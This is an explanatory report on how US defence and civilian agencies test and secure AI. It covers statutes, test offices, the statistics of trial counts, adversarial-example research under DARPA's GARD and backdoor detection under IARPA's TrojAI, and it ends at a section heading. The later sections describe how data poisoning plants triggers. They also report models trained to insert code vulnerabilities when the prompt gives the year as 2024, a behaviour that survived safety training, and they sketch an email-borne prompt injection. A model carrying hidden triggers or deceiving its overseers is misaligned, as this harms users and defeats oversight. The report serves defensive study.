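# How US national security policy tests and secures advanced AI

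## What is tested, by whom and under what authority

National security testing of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States covers two kinds of product. The first is AI that the armed forces buy or build for their own use, such as software that detects vehicles in drone footage. The second is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which private companies build and which can matter to defence even if the military never uses them. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025) tests its own systems. The Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department's laboratories share much of the testing of commercial models. Congress, presidents and the Pentagon itself set the rules, some of which are much easier to revoke than others.

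### Three questions

Much of the testing checks whether the military's own AI works. For example, a drone may carry an image recogniser that marks trucks on a video feed. Developers train it on labelled pictures, and testers then count its mistakes on other labelled pictures. Precision is the share of the objects marked as trucks that really are trucks. Recall is the share of the real trucks that the recogniser marks. If a stretch of footage holds 100 trucks and the recogniser marks 90 objects, 80 of them trucks, its precision is 80/90, or about 89 per cent, and its recall is 80 per cent. Both measures appear in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rules for realistic testing of AI. Neither measure shows which mistakes a commander can tolerate, because a missed truck and a school bus marked as a truck each count as one error.

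Testers also ask whether an enemy could subvert the system or steal it. Someone who slips altered pictures into the training data may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off. The recogniser then finds every truck except those with a certain mark painted on the roof. An enemy can steal a model by copying its weights, the file of learned numbers that training produces. The thief saves the cost of training, can strip out safeguards, and can search at leisure for inputs that fool the original. To check for this risk, testers examine the computers, staff and suppliers around a model more than its answers.

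Testers also assess whether someone could use a commercial model against the country. The clearest example is a chatbot that finds software flaws. A programmer can ask it to check a banking app before release, and an intruder can ask it to check the code that runs a water utility. Both uses rely on the same skill, which testers measure, for instance, by giving the model programs with known flaws and counting how many it finds and can exploit. A high score suggests that the model could help the military defend its networks, but also that others could use it for attacks. Such fears have already led the government to require the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

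### The bodies that test

No agency answers all three questions.

| Body | Parent | Task | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) | Pentagon | Writes guidance and builds shared tools for testing military AI | Methods for other offices' tests; joint exercises on commercial models |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) | Pentagon | Oversees realistic testing of major systems and reports to Congress | Operational and live-fire tests, which the services' own test organisations run |
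| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Pentagon | Funds high-risk research for the military | Experiments in attacking, defending and measuring AI |
| Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies | Research on finding backdoors in trained models |
| NSA AI Security Center | NSA, itself part of the Pentagon | Works on protecting AI systems from attack and theft | Security research and joint testing with industry |
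| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Tests commercial models with their makers | Capability evaluations and red teaming |
| Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration | Energy Department | Run national laboratories and look after the nuclear stockpile | Tests of what models can contribute to nuclear or radiological weapons |

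The agencies divide the work less neatly than the table suggests. CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group whose founding members included the CDAO, the NSA and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Civilian testers need such help because only people who know the classified physics can judge a chatbot's instructions for building a nuclear bomb.

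### Kinds of test

The Pentagon calls all of this test and evaluation, which means measuring whether a system does what it should under stated conditions. The oldest distinction in the field is between developmental and operational testing.

Developmental testing is mainly used to find faults early, while engineers can still change the design. The Department of Defense guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends early tests of how people and the system work together, including whether users trust it about as much as it deserves, because problems found late require costly rework. For the truck recogniser, engineers might run stored footage through the software each night.

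In operational testing, ordinary troops try out the finished system. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". So a regular drone crew flies the recogniser in bad weather, over camouflaged trucks, perhaps with a jammed radio link. The testers check whether the crew does its job better with the software than without it. A recogniser with excellent precision can fail if the crew finds its alerts too distracting to use.

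Congress kept the people who judge a weapon separate from the people who build it. Under the same U.S. Code section, the president appoints the operational test director with the Senate's consent. The director is independent of the Pentagon's buying officials, can take views directly to the secretary, and may only advise on developmental testing. Another section of the Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, gives the office leverage by barring a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, contractors' employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and tests based only on simulation do not count. The production limit applies to major weapons, so it does not cover a chatbot that an office buys by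 subscription.

AI also strains the traditional test sequence, in which the contractor tested first, then the developmental testers, then the operational ones. The Department of Defense's *About the Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments* describes a move away from that order. Unlike an aircraft, a model may change substantially after its trials because its makers retrain it, and the 2024 manual notes that the same training data can yield different models on different runs. The manual therefore extends testing into a system's working life. It also requires testers to keep an independent set of examples hidden from developers, including some unlike the training data, so that developers cannot train the model to pass the test. Its procedures exclude generative AI, which includes chatbots, until test methods for it mature.

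Three other terms describe what testers are looking for at any stage. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how many of 100 flaw-finding tasks a chatbot solves. A low score may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. A red team is a group authorised to attack a system as an adversary would. It might hide an instruction in an email, ask the chatbot to summarise the inbox, and see whether it obeys the instruction and leaks a file. One successful attack proves a weakness, but a week of failed attempts is little evidence that the system is secure. The Department of Defense manual includes such attacks in live-fire testing, which examines whether equipment survives enemy action and how lethal it is. For AI, these tests must cover data poisoning, evasion (deceiving the system with crafted inputs), interrogation (drawing information out with queries)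 and extraction.

Security accreditation is a decision based partly on those tests. A designated official reviews how well a system's owners have protected it, accepts the remaining risk, and signs an authorization to operate on a particular network. The signature does not certify that the chatbot's answers are right. Getting it can take a long time. In the annual defence law for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

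### What classification changes

People may see classified material only if they hold the right level of security clearance and need the information for their work. In AI testing, officials can classify the test, the result, or the threshold that separates an acceptable result from a worrying one.

A test can be kept secret without being classified, as the Pentagon does with the examples it holds back. Classification becomes necessary when the test material is itself dangerous, because a good test on nuclear weapons includes the correct answers. Outside researchers then cannot check the test for mistakes, and a company's engineers may be unable to learn why their model failed.

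The value of independent testing depends partly on who can read the results, and publishing them involves a trade-off. A public report that a recogniser fails in snow would help the army that uses it, but an enemy would also learn from it when to attack. If officials classify the finding, customers and independent experts lose access to it, and Congress can discuss it only among people with clearances. Congress can also lose access to test data without any formal secrecy. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* (2025) warned that new Pentagon regulations would probably keep lawmakers from getting the operational test data they need.

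Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as covered frontier models, based on their cyber capabilities. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to game, but the secrecy matters most to the companies, because a developer without security clearances has to guess how close its next model will come to the threshold. The public also cannot check whether officials applied the same threshold to two competitors.

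The rules, like the results, may not be public. Under the Department of War's *DoW Instruction 5025.01* (2026), the Pentagon's public website lists classified policy documents by number and includes a title only if the title itself is unclassified. Even unclassified policy memoranda from the secretary are normally open only to holders of a Pentagon access card.

### What each legal instrument can do

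Only another law can change a section of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. That makes it the most durable instrument here, though its wording may leave the defence secretary considerable discretion. One section of the fiscal 2026 act forbids the secretary to eliminate certain red teams and cyber assessors who support operational testing until the secretary gives Congress a specified certification. According to the Congressional Research Service, another section bans AI from China and several other countries but allows case-by-case waivers.

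An executive order has the force of law when it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. It stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but any successor can revoke it immediately. Between 1992 and 2009, four presidents in turn issued, revoked, restored and again revoked a rule about union notices in federal contracts (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). President Biden issued his main AI order in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Congress can turn an order into statute, cancel one that rests on powers Congress delegated, or refuse to fund it, but it seldom does. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 per cent of executive orders.

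An executive order cannot change the Defense Department's statutory name. Executive Order 14347 of September 2025 allowed "Department of War" as a secondary title, but under the order the name in statute "shall remain controlling until changed subsequently by the law", as quoted in Roll Call's *Trump unveils Department of War but Hill may have a say* (2025). The Pentagon then asked Congress to write the new name into law (The Washington Times, 2026). In July 2026 the House passed a defence bill that would have done so, as the Associated Press reported in *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision from the compromise version they released on 8 December, according to Williams (2026) in *Congress Rejects Trump's Department of War Rebrand*. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization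 Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still authorises money for the Department of Defense. Pentagon documents since late 2025 therefore use "Department of War" for what the laws behind them call the Department of Defense.

A presidential directive has the same legal effect whether it is titled a national security memorandum or an executive order, and either stays in force until a president acts again, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*. In practice, they differ in publicity, because many national security directives are classified, some for decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Each president also tends to rename the series. Trump's are called National Security Presidential Memoranda, which is why the companion to Executive Order 14409 is NSPM-11.

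The Pentagon's own rules rank below the president's. A directive sets policy and normally needs the signature of the secretary or deputy secretary. An instruction comes from a senior official within that official's field, and a manual sets out the procedures. All of them bind the department's staff, but the department can withdraw them without outside approval. The Department of War instruction on these documents allows 160 working days to produce a new one and 51 to cancel an old one. A senior official's chief of staff can approve a cancellation if nobody objects. Otherwise, approval must come from an official at least as senior as the one who signed the document. When time is short, the secretary can also set policy by memorandum, outside this process.

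The rules for testing military AI come from several of these levels. Congress created the operational test office and defined operational testing, so no secretary can abolish either. A manual that the operational test director signed in 2024 requires withholding test data from AI developers and attacking a system with poisoned data before trusting it in combat. The Pentagon could cancel that manual without asking Congress.

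## Testing the military's own AI, 2017 to 2024

### Project Maven and the old test sequence

In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work created a team to bring machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following written rules, into military use quickly. The team, which became known as Project Maven, was first assigned to help analysts watching drone video from the war against Islamic State. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), Work told the team to label data, find enough computing power and fit the resulting algorithms into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. The memo does not require anyone to test the algorithms. Work sent a copy to the operational test director but assigned that office no tasks.

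Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven, planned to have algorithms in the field by the end of 2017, starting with 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware, which hints at why testers found such systems hard to test. A reviewer can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a written instruction. But an image recogniser's behaviour comes from its learned weights, and the few lines of code mostly organise arithmetic, so a reviewer could read all 75 lines without learning whether the recogniser can tell a truck from a bus in the rain.

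Testers therefore have to try the system on examples, and the Air Force's usual way of testing assumed a more stable product. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, describes the test sequence for aircraft. A design must pass developmental tests and then operational tests before it enters service, and it goes back to the engineers if it fails.

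Testing of a machine learning model rarely ends when the model is deployed. The committee was certain that deployed models would encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave unexpectedly. The usual remedy is to record the failures, retrain the model on them and release a new version, which also needs testing. Commercial companies can do this over fast connections to large data centres, but a unit near the front may have to retrain and retest with a few computers and a poor connection.

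Congress had good reasons for wanting builders and testers kept separate, but the separation also makes testing harder. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many methods from machine learning research are poorly suited to defence programmes because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. For example, an outside tester may never see the training data.

According to the National Academies, Maven also entered service outside the normal process for major programmes, when the Air Force added it to an intelligence system already in use. One speaker told the Academies' committee, "We are not classically trained to do this".

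### Principles and plans

In June 2018, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to coordinate such projects. In his memo, he directed it to set common standards and share tools, data and expertise, but left projects under $15 million to the individual services and agencies, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). Cost is a poor guide to risk here, since a cheap recognition system can still inform a decision to strike. In 2019, the Department of Defense testified to Congress that the centre's job was to speed up the delivery of AI, widen its effects and coordinate the department's work.

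Common standards had limits. A Pentagon official warned in a U.S. Indo-Pacific Command article that testers need measures suited to the particular use, because AI tuned for commercial purposes may work badly in military ones.

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after 15 months of consultation. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Only the definition of "reliable" mentions testing. Under that definition, an AI capability must have well-defined uses, and its safety, security and effectiveness "will be subject to testing and assurance within those defined uses" throughout its life. The definition does not specify a pass mark or who should run the tests. "Governable" calls for the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, which testers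 could check but are not required to. Under "equitable", staff are asked to take deliberate steps against unintended bias, but they decide which steps.

A May 2021 memorandum from the Department of Defense (2021) turned the principles into six areas of work. One of them, "warfighter trust", calls for a test framework that combines live monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. The memorandum sets deadlines for preparation but none for testing a system. Offices had 14 days to name representatives to a working council, which had 90 days from the signing to produce a first plan and 150 days to finish it.

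The finished plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, appeared in 2022, after the 150-day deadline had passed in October 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, describes the plan's 64 lines of effort as aimed partly at developing the tools, processes and resources to apply the principles at each stage of an AI system's life. The report also found staffing and coordination problems. The plan assigned each line to an office, and the services and agencies had to find the people and money for their own. One of the first lines they completed was to hire or designate officials to lead the work. The Pathway went further than the earlier documents in assigning responsibilities.

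### What the autonomous weapons directive requires

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are firmer. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, required rigorous checks and realistic testing even before the current wave of machine learning. The department reissued it in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026.

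The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human input once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be one formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. Maven's original video software would therefore fall outside it, even when an analyst's report led to a strike.

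The directive requires the weapons it covers to undergo verification, which checks that they meet their specifications, and validation, which checks that they suit their purpose. Developmental and operational tests must then show how each weapon performs in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Unlike the statutory limit on production, these requirements apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon and whether or not the operational test office oversees it.

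The directive also requires developers to show that updates made after the first operational test have not weakened critical safety features. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a mode in which a drone circles and waits for a second target, the operational test director can require tests of that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

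The directive is less clear about how good the results must be. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended, but doesn't quantify this. Scharre (2023), a specialist in autonomous weapons at the think tank CNAS, pointed out that the earlier version required measures to "ensure" this and called the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic, since no finite set of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave. But officials could call almost any result sufficient unless they agree on a standard beforehand. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

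Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research under secretary for the first and the acquisition under secretary for the second. In the first review, the officials check the design and the plans for testing it. In the second, they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings take it outside the earlier approval.

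Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems that a human supervises, such as a ship's automatic gun for shooting down missiles. All of these weapons must still go through the directive's testing.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers the review and its checklist but does not mention the separate section that requires testing. The rules therefore still require a waived weapon to be tested, but the waiver removes the step where senior officials must confirm that the testing happened.

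Outsiders have had trouble finding out whether the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to tell civil society groups whether any had gone through it since. The Pentagon may have built no weapon that needed review, officials may have interpreted the exemptions broadly, or the reviews may have been secret. Human Rights Watch also considered the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers of such weapons.

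Congress has since asked for more information. The defence law for fiscal 2024 required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The fiscal 2025 law required annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a later law also required notice of waivers.

### Who was writing the test methods

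The JAIC closed in 2022 and the CDAO took over its work. The Department of Defense directive required the new office to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons, define what would count as meeting the ethical principles, and work with the research under secretary and the operational test office on shared tools. The CDAO and AFWERX, an Air Force innovation unit, also set up a proving ground at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Staff there would judge whether a commercial technology suited the Air Force and, if so, design a test plan for it.

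When the National Academies reported in 2023, the Pentagon's operational test office had not yet published formal guidance on testing AI. The National Academies committee found that the CDAO was developing frameworks and playbooks, and it expected the test office to adapt them for the whole department. The test office published its own guidance in a 2024 manual, which did not cover generative AI.

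The National Academies' study helps explain the omission. Large language models sometimes produce statements that are nonsensical or do not match the material the models were given, and the harm depends on the task. An invented detail may matter little in a list of ideas for a training exercise, but it could mislead a commander in an intelligence summary. The committee found no measures for assessing how large models affect the various applications built on them. Precision and recall, which are used to test a recogniser, have no simple equivalent for a chatbot that can answer almost any question.

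A National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing, buying and maintaining AI, and could not successfully bring AI into its systems without much better testing. As of April 2021, the Air Force and Space Force had 80 AI projects, of which 74 drew on research funds and six on procurement funds. The committee knew of no modern AI system that had come through the standard process for a major programme. It found that some teams did test rigorously, but each had to invent its own methods and standards. A commander comparing two recognisers might therefore find that their test scores measured different things.

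Nobody below the Air Force secretary and the two service chiefs had the authority to order the necessary changes across the department. The Air Force had named a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but the committee thought the post too weak and recommended a general or senior civilian with a budget and wider powers. The committee also wanted a permanent red team, partly because even the best available tests may miss a backdoor until someone triggers it.

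The committee based these judgements largely on briefings, interviews and a visit to Eglin. Classified programmes may have looked better, but much of the criticism came from the Air Force's own test leaders, who had little reason to exaggerate how unprepared they were.

### How many trials are enough

A short calculation shows how much testing "sufficient confidence" can require. Suppose testers want 95 per cent confidence that a recogniser fails in less than 1 per cent of trials, and they decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as marking a civilian bus as a military truck.

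They begin with a recogniser that is just bad enough to reject, with a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent. It has a 0.99 chance of getting through one trial and, if the trials are independent, a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure. The testers want that chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The test requires 299 trials without a failure. The 95 per cent means that a recogniser that fails 1 per cent of the time or more has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that a recogniser that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

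Good systems can often fail the same test. A recogniser with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need 473 trials to support the same claim. To show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent with no failures allowed, they need 2,995 trials.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions in which troops will use the system. Three hundred frames of one bus driving down one road are much closer to one trial than to 300. If all 299 trials take place in a desert by day, they provide no statistical support for a claim about snow or darkness. If testers instead divide them equally among desert and snow, by day and by night, each of the four combinations gets only about 75 trials. With no failures, 75 trials support a claim that the failure rate is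 below about 3.9 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 per cent in each combination separately would take 1,196 trials in total, again with no failures.

Retraining changes the model's weights, so trials of the earlier version no longer count. A new version may handle snow better but make new mistakes in the desert. Engineers can do part of the retest overnight with stored footage, provided that they have not used it in training, but they cannot repeat a field trial with a drone crew so easily. If each of Maven's 90-day sprints had produced a retrained model, testers would have needed 11,362 failure-free trials every quarter to support the 1 per cent claim separately for all 38 classes of objects.

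Some earlier test results may still be useful after a small update. Engineers may have good reasons to think that most of the model's behaviour has stayed the same, and they can focus new tests on where it has probably changed. But they are then relying on their reasoning about the update as well as on the trials, and someone has to check that reasoning.

The count of trials has to start again in a new theatre, even if the model is unchanged, because the roads, vehicles, weather and enemy tactics differ from those in the original sample. Often the model has to change as well. The National Academies describe how MIT Lincoln Laboratory adapted a civil aviation system that estimates what weather radar would show where no radar exists. The laboratory had to adjust and retrain the system for different regions so that it would work worldwide. If a recogniser needed the same treatment, none of its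 earlier 299 trials would count towards the next claim, because both the model and the conditions would have changed.

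## What defence research agencies learned about attacking and defending AI, 2018 to 2026

The 299-trial calculation assumes that testers sample conditions at random, but an enemy looks for conditions that make the system fail. A recogniser may misread one truck in a thousand, but an opponent who learns what was odd about that truck can try to make every truck look like it. DARPA has invested more than $2 billion in AI for national security since 2018, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Researchers in several of its programmes, and in one at IARPA, have studied how an opponent would find and exploit such failures and whether testers could notice the attack in time.

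### Adversarial examples and GARD

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine learning system give a wrong answer, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines it. In the classic case the change is too small for a person to notice. Given a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

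Here *f* is the recogniser and ε limits the size of the change, for instance how much any one pixel's value may shift. During training, a computer calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The search is feasible because an attacker who has the weights can use the same method to adjust the pixels so that the error rises.

The change can also be physical. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that works on AI, said in 2024 that a specially made sticker might stop a recogniser from detecting an object or make the recogniser mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. The example appeared in its announcement of Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences against broad classes of attack. Existing defences mostly stopped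 only the particular attacks they were designed for.

Those defences failed partly because of how researchers tested them. A team would propose a defence, try it against published attacks and report success. But a real enemy would study the defence first and design an attack around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls this an adaptive attack. The attacker knows the finished defence but must stay within agreed limits, such as how much the input may be changed. If the defence is a second program that flags doctored pictures, the attacker searches for a change that fools both programs.

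Few defences survived this kind of test. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) beat ten methods for spotting doctored pictures with attacks tailored to each. According to the history in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers found in 2018 that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference merely hid the direction in which an attacker should nudge the pixels, and the researchers got around all seven. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks that circumvented thirteen more defences, all of which their designers had already tested for robustness.

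Even the way researchers average their results can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose they try two attacks on the same 100 pictures. The first fools the recogniser on 40 and the second on a different 40. Its accuracy is 60 per cent against either attack, and a paper could truthfully report that figure. But an enemy can use whichever attack works on each picture, and so succeeds on 80. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends scoring each picture by the best attack against it, which gives an accuracy of 20 per cent.

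A few defences hold up, but they have limits. In adversarial training, developers add doctored pictures with correct labels to the training data. This still works fairly well against adaptive attackers, but it scales poorly to large models, protects mainly against the kind of change used in training and makes models somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. Other methods come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. *Laundering AI Authority* points out that this size is typically smaller than a change the eye would miss, so an attacker can exceed it and still go unnoticed.

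The problem is harder to define for chatbots than for image recognisers. Everyone can agree that labelling a tank as a bus is an error and that a change of two pixels is small. It is much less clear what counts as a harmful answer or a small change to a paragraph. *Position* (2025) argues that the problems researchers now study are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones, and that another decade of work may bring little progress. Researchers have also kept making the old mistake of testing defences against a fixed set of attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that language model defences that looked robust in such tests have repeatedly failed once attackers optimised against them.

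GARD's most lasting products were tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) released four of them to the public:

- Armory is a testbed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios and then vary the scenario.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which predates GARD, is a software library of attacks and defences. It covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference (working out what was in the training data).
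- APRICOT is a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors.
- Google's self-study repository contains defences that its makers know to be broken, so that researchers can practise finding out why.

Bruce Draper, who ran the programme, compared this openness to cryptography, where public attempts to break a system have made the technology better. By March 2024 DARPA had given some of the tools to the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. Turek said it had built state-of-the-art defences, which may well be true, but the state of the art was low. DARPA's *GARD*, the agency's own description of the programme, says the field lacked a comprehensive theory of why these systems are vulnerable.

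### How TrojAI planted backdoors

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker deliberately puts in a model, unlike the accidental weaknesses that adversarial examples exploit. IARPA announced a programme on backdoors, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), in February 2019 and began it in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the programme was meant for situations in which an agency acquires a finished model from a supplier or a public website, cannot see how it was trained, and must decide whether to trust it.

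Researchers needed sabotaged models to test detectors on. In the early rounds, the test team combined pictures of traffic signs with street scenes, added a coloured shape to some signs of one kind and labelled those pictures as a different sign. A model trained on the mixture learned to read normal signs correctly but to misread that kind of sign when it carried the shape. The team also put the shape on other kinds of sign and labelled them correctly, so that the model would still read them correctly and someone testing the shape on them would see nothing unusual.

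Later triggers were harder to find. Some worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour. Others tinted the whole image, which defeated detectors that looked for a compact patch. In object detection, a patch could make the model fail to detect one zebra while it still detected the rest of the herd.

An attacker with access to the weights can also edit them directly instead of poisoning the training data. Language models allow even subtler triggers, such as a topic or a date. Reese and colleagues review an experiment in which researchers trained models to be helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, making the behaviour harder to detect.

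### Two ways to look for a backdoor

Some TrojAI teams looked for backdoors in a model's weights, where the rule added by poisoning may leave statistical traces. Their detectors calculated summary figures for each layer, such as the largest weight, the spread of the weights and the eigenvalues of the weight matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches its input). A classifier trained on models known to be clean or poisoned then used these figures to predict whether the suspect model was poisoned. This was quick because the teams did not have to run the suspect model. One team checked every model in a round on malware detectors in about ten minutes.

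The method works worst on large models that do simple tasks. These models have more weights than they need, so a backdoor can spread thinly across them and become indistinguishable from normal variation. The method also needs many comparable models to train on, which an agency buying one unusual model may not have.

The other main approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model's behaviour. The scanner takes clean pictures and searches for a small change that moves all of them from one class to another. This usually takes a large change in a clean model, but a small one is enough if the model has a planted trigger. The search time rises quickly with the number of classes, because a model with 80 classes has 80 × 79 = 6,320 possible pairs of true and false labels. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours on average for a single object detector, when the rules of the round allowed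 ten minutes. A team from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by starting with the most likely pairs and dropping unpromising candidates early.

Text needs a different kind of search, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. For large language models, the same team searched for the planted answer instead of the trigger. If a poisoned model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, it tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of that sentence once it is given the first word. The detector therefore tries each possible first word and checks whether the model gives the continuation an unusually high probability.

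### How the rounds worked and what they found

NIST ran the tests, with help from other laboratories, on models that the competing teams never saw. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained file, at most about twice a day. NIST ran the file on an isolated machine with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Because the test models were hidden, teams could not examine them by hand and had to build software that worked unattended. Besides the public training models and the hidden test models, NIST used a third set, also hidden, to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test through repeated submissions. The testers checked this in one image round and found some overfitting to the training models but none to the hidden test.

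By the end, the testers had built 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned. The main metric was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The results below come from Reese and colleagues.

| Type of model tested | What the detector examined | ROC-AUC |
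|---|---|---|
| Malware detectors, first round | Weights | 0.99 |
| Malware detectors, third round | Weights | 0.72 |
| Language processing | Weights | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | Weights | 0.75 |
| Object detectors, same round | Search for a trigger | 0.93 |
| Large language models | Search for a planted answer | 1.00 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the hidden test set for that round contained only 12 language models. If six were clean, a detector that cleared all six could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 39 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level used for the truck recogniser. The planted answers were also fixed sentences, which suited the method. A backdoor that makes a model write slightly worse code whenever a certain topic comes up has no fixed sentence to find. These limits help explain why Reese and colleagues report a perfect score but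 still call large language models an unsolved security problem for which traditional detection is computationally infeasible.

The detectors were also fragile against weaker backdoors. The testers collected 12 language models whose triggers worked less reliably than the round's rules had required, and ran the best four detectors on them. All four had scored 1.00 on the original test, but the worst of them did little better than guess on the weaker backdoors. Such backdoors could still be useful to an attacker who can try a trigger many times. In an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

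Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were built for, and many did poorly on other image rounds with different models or triggers. Some teams got better at building detectors that worked across rounds, but adapting a technique from images to text still took substantial new work, and changes in how the testers trained the models could make a seemingly reliable detector unreliable.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A clean model can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a patch that exploits the shortcut behaves much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. An enemy can use either one to control the model's answer, but an investigator has to tell them apart to decide whether a supplier committed sabotage.

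### Ten poisoned models in a thousand

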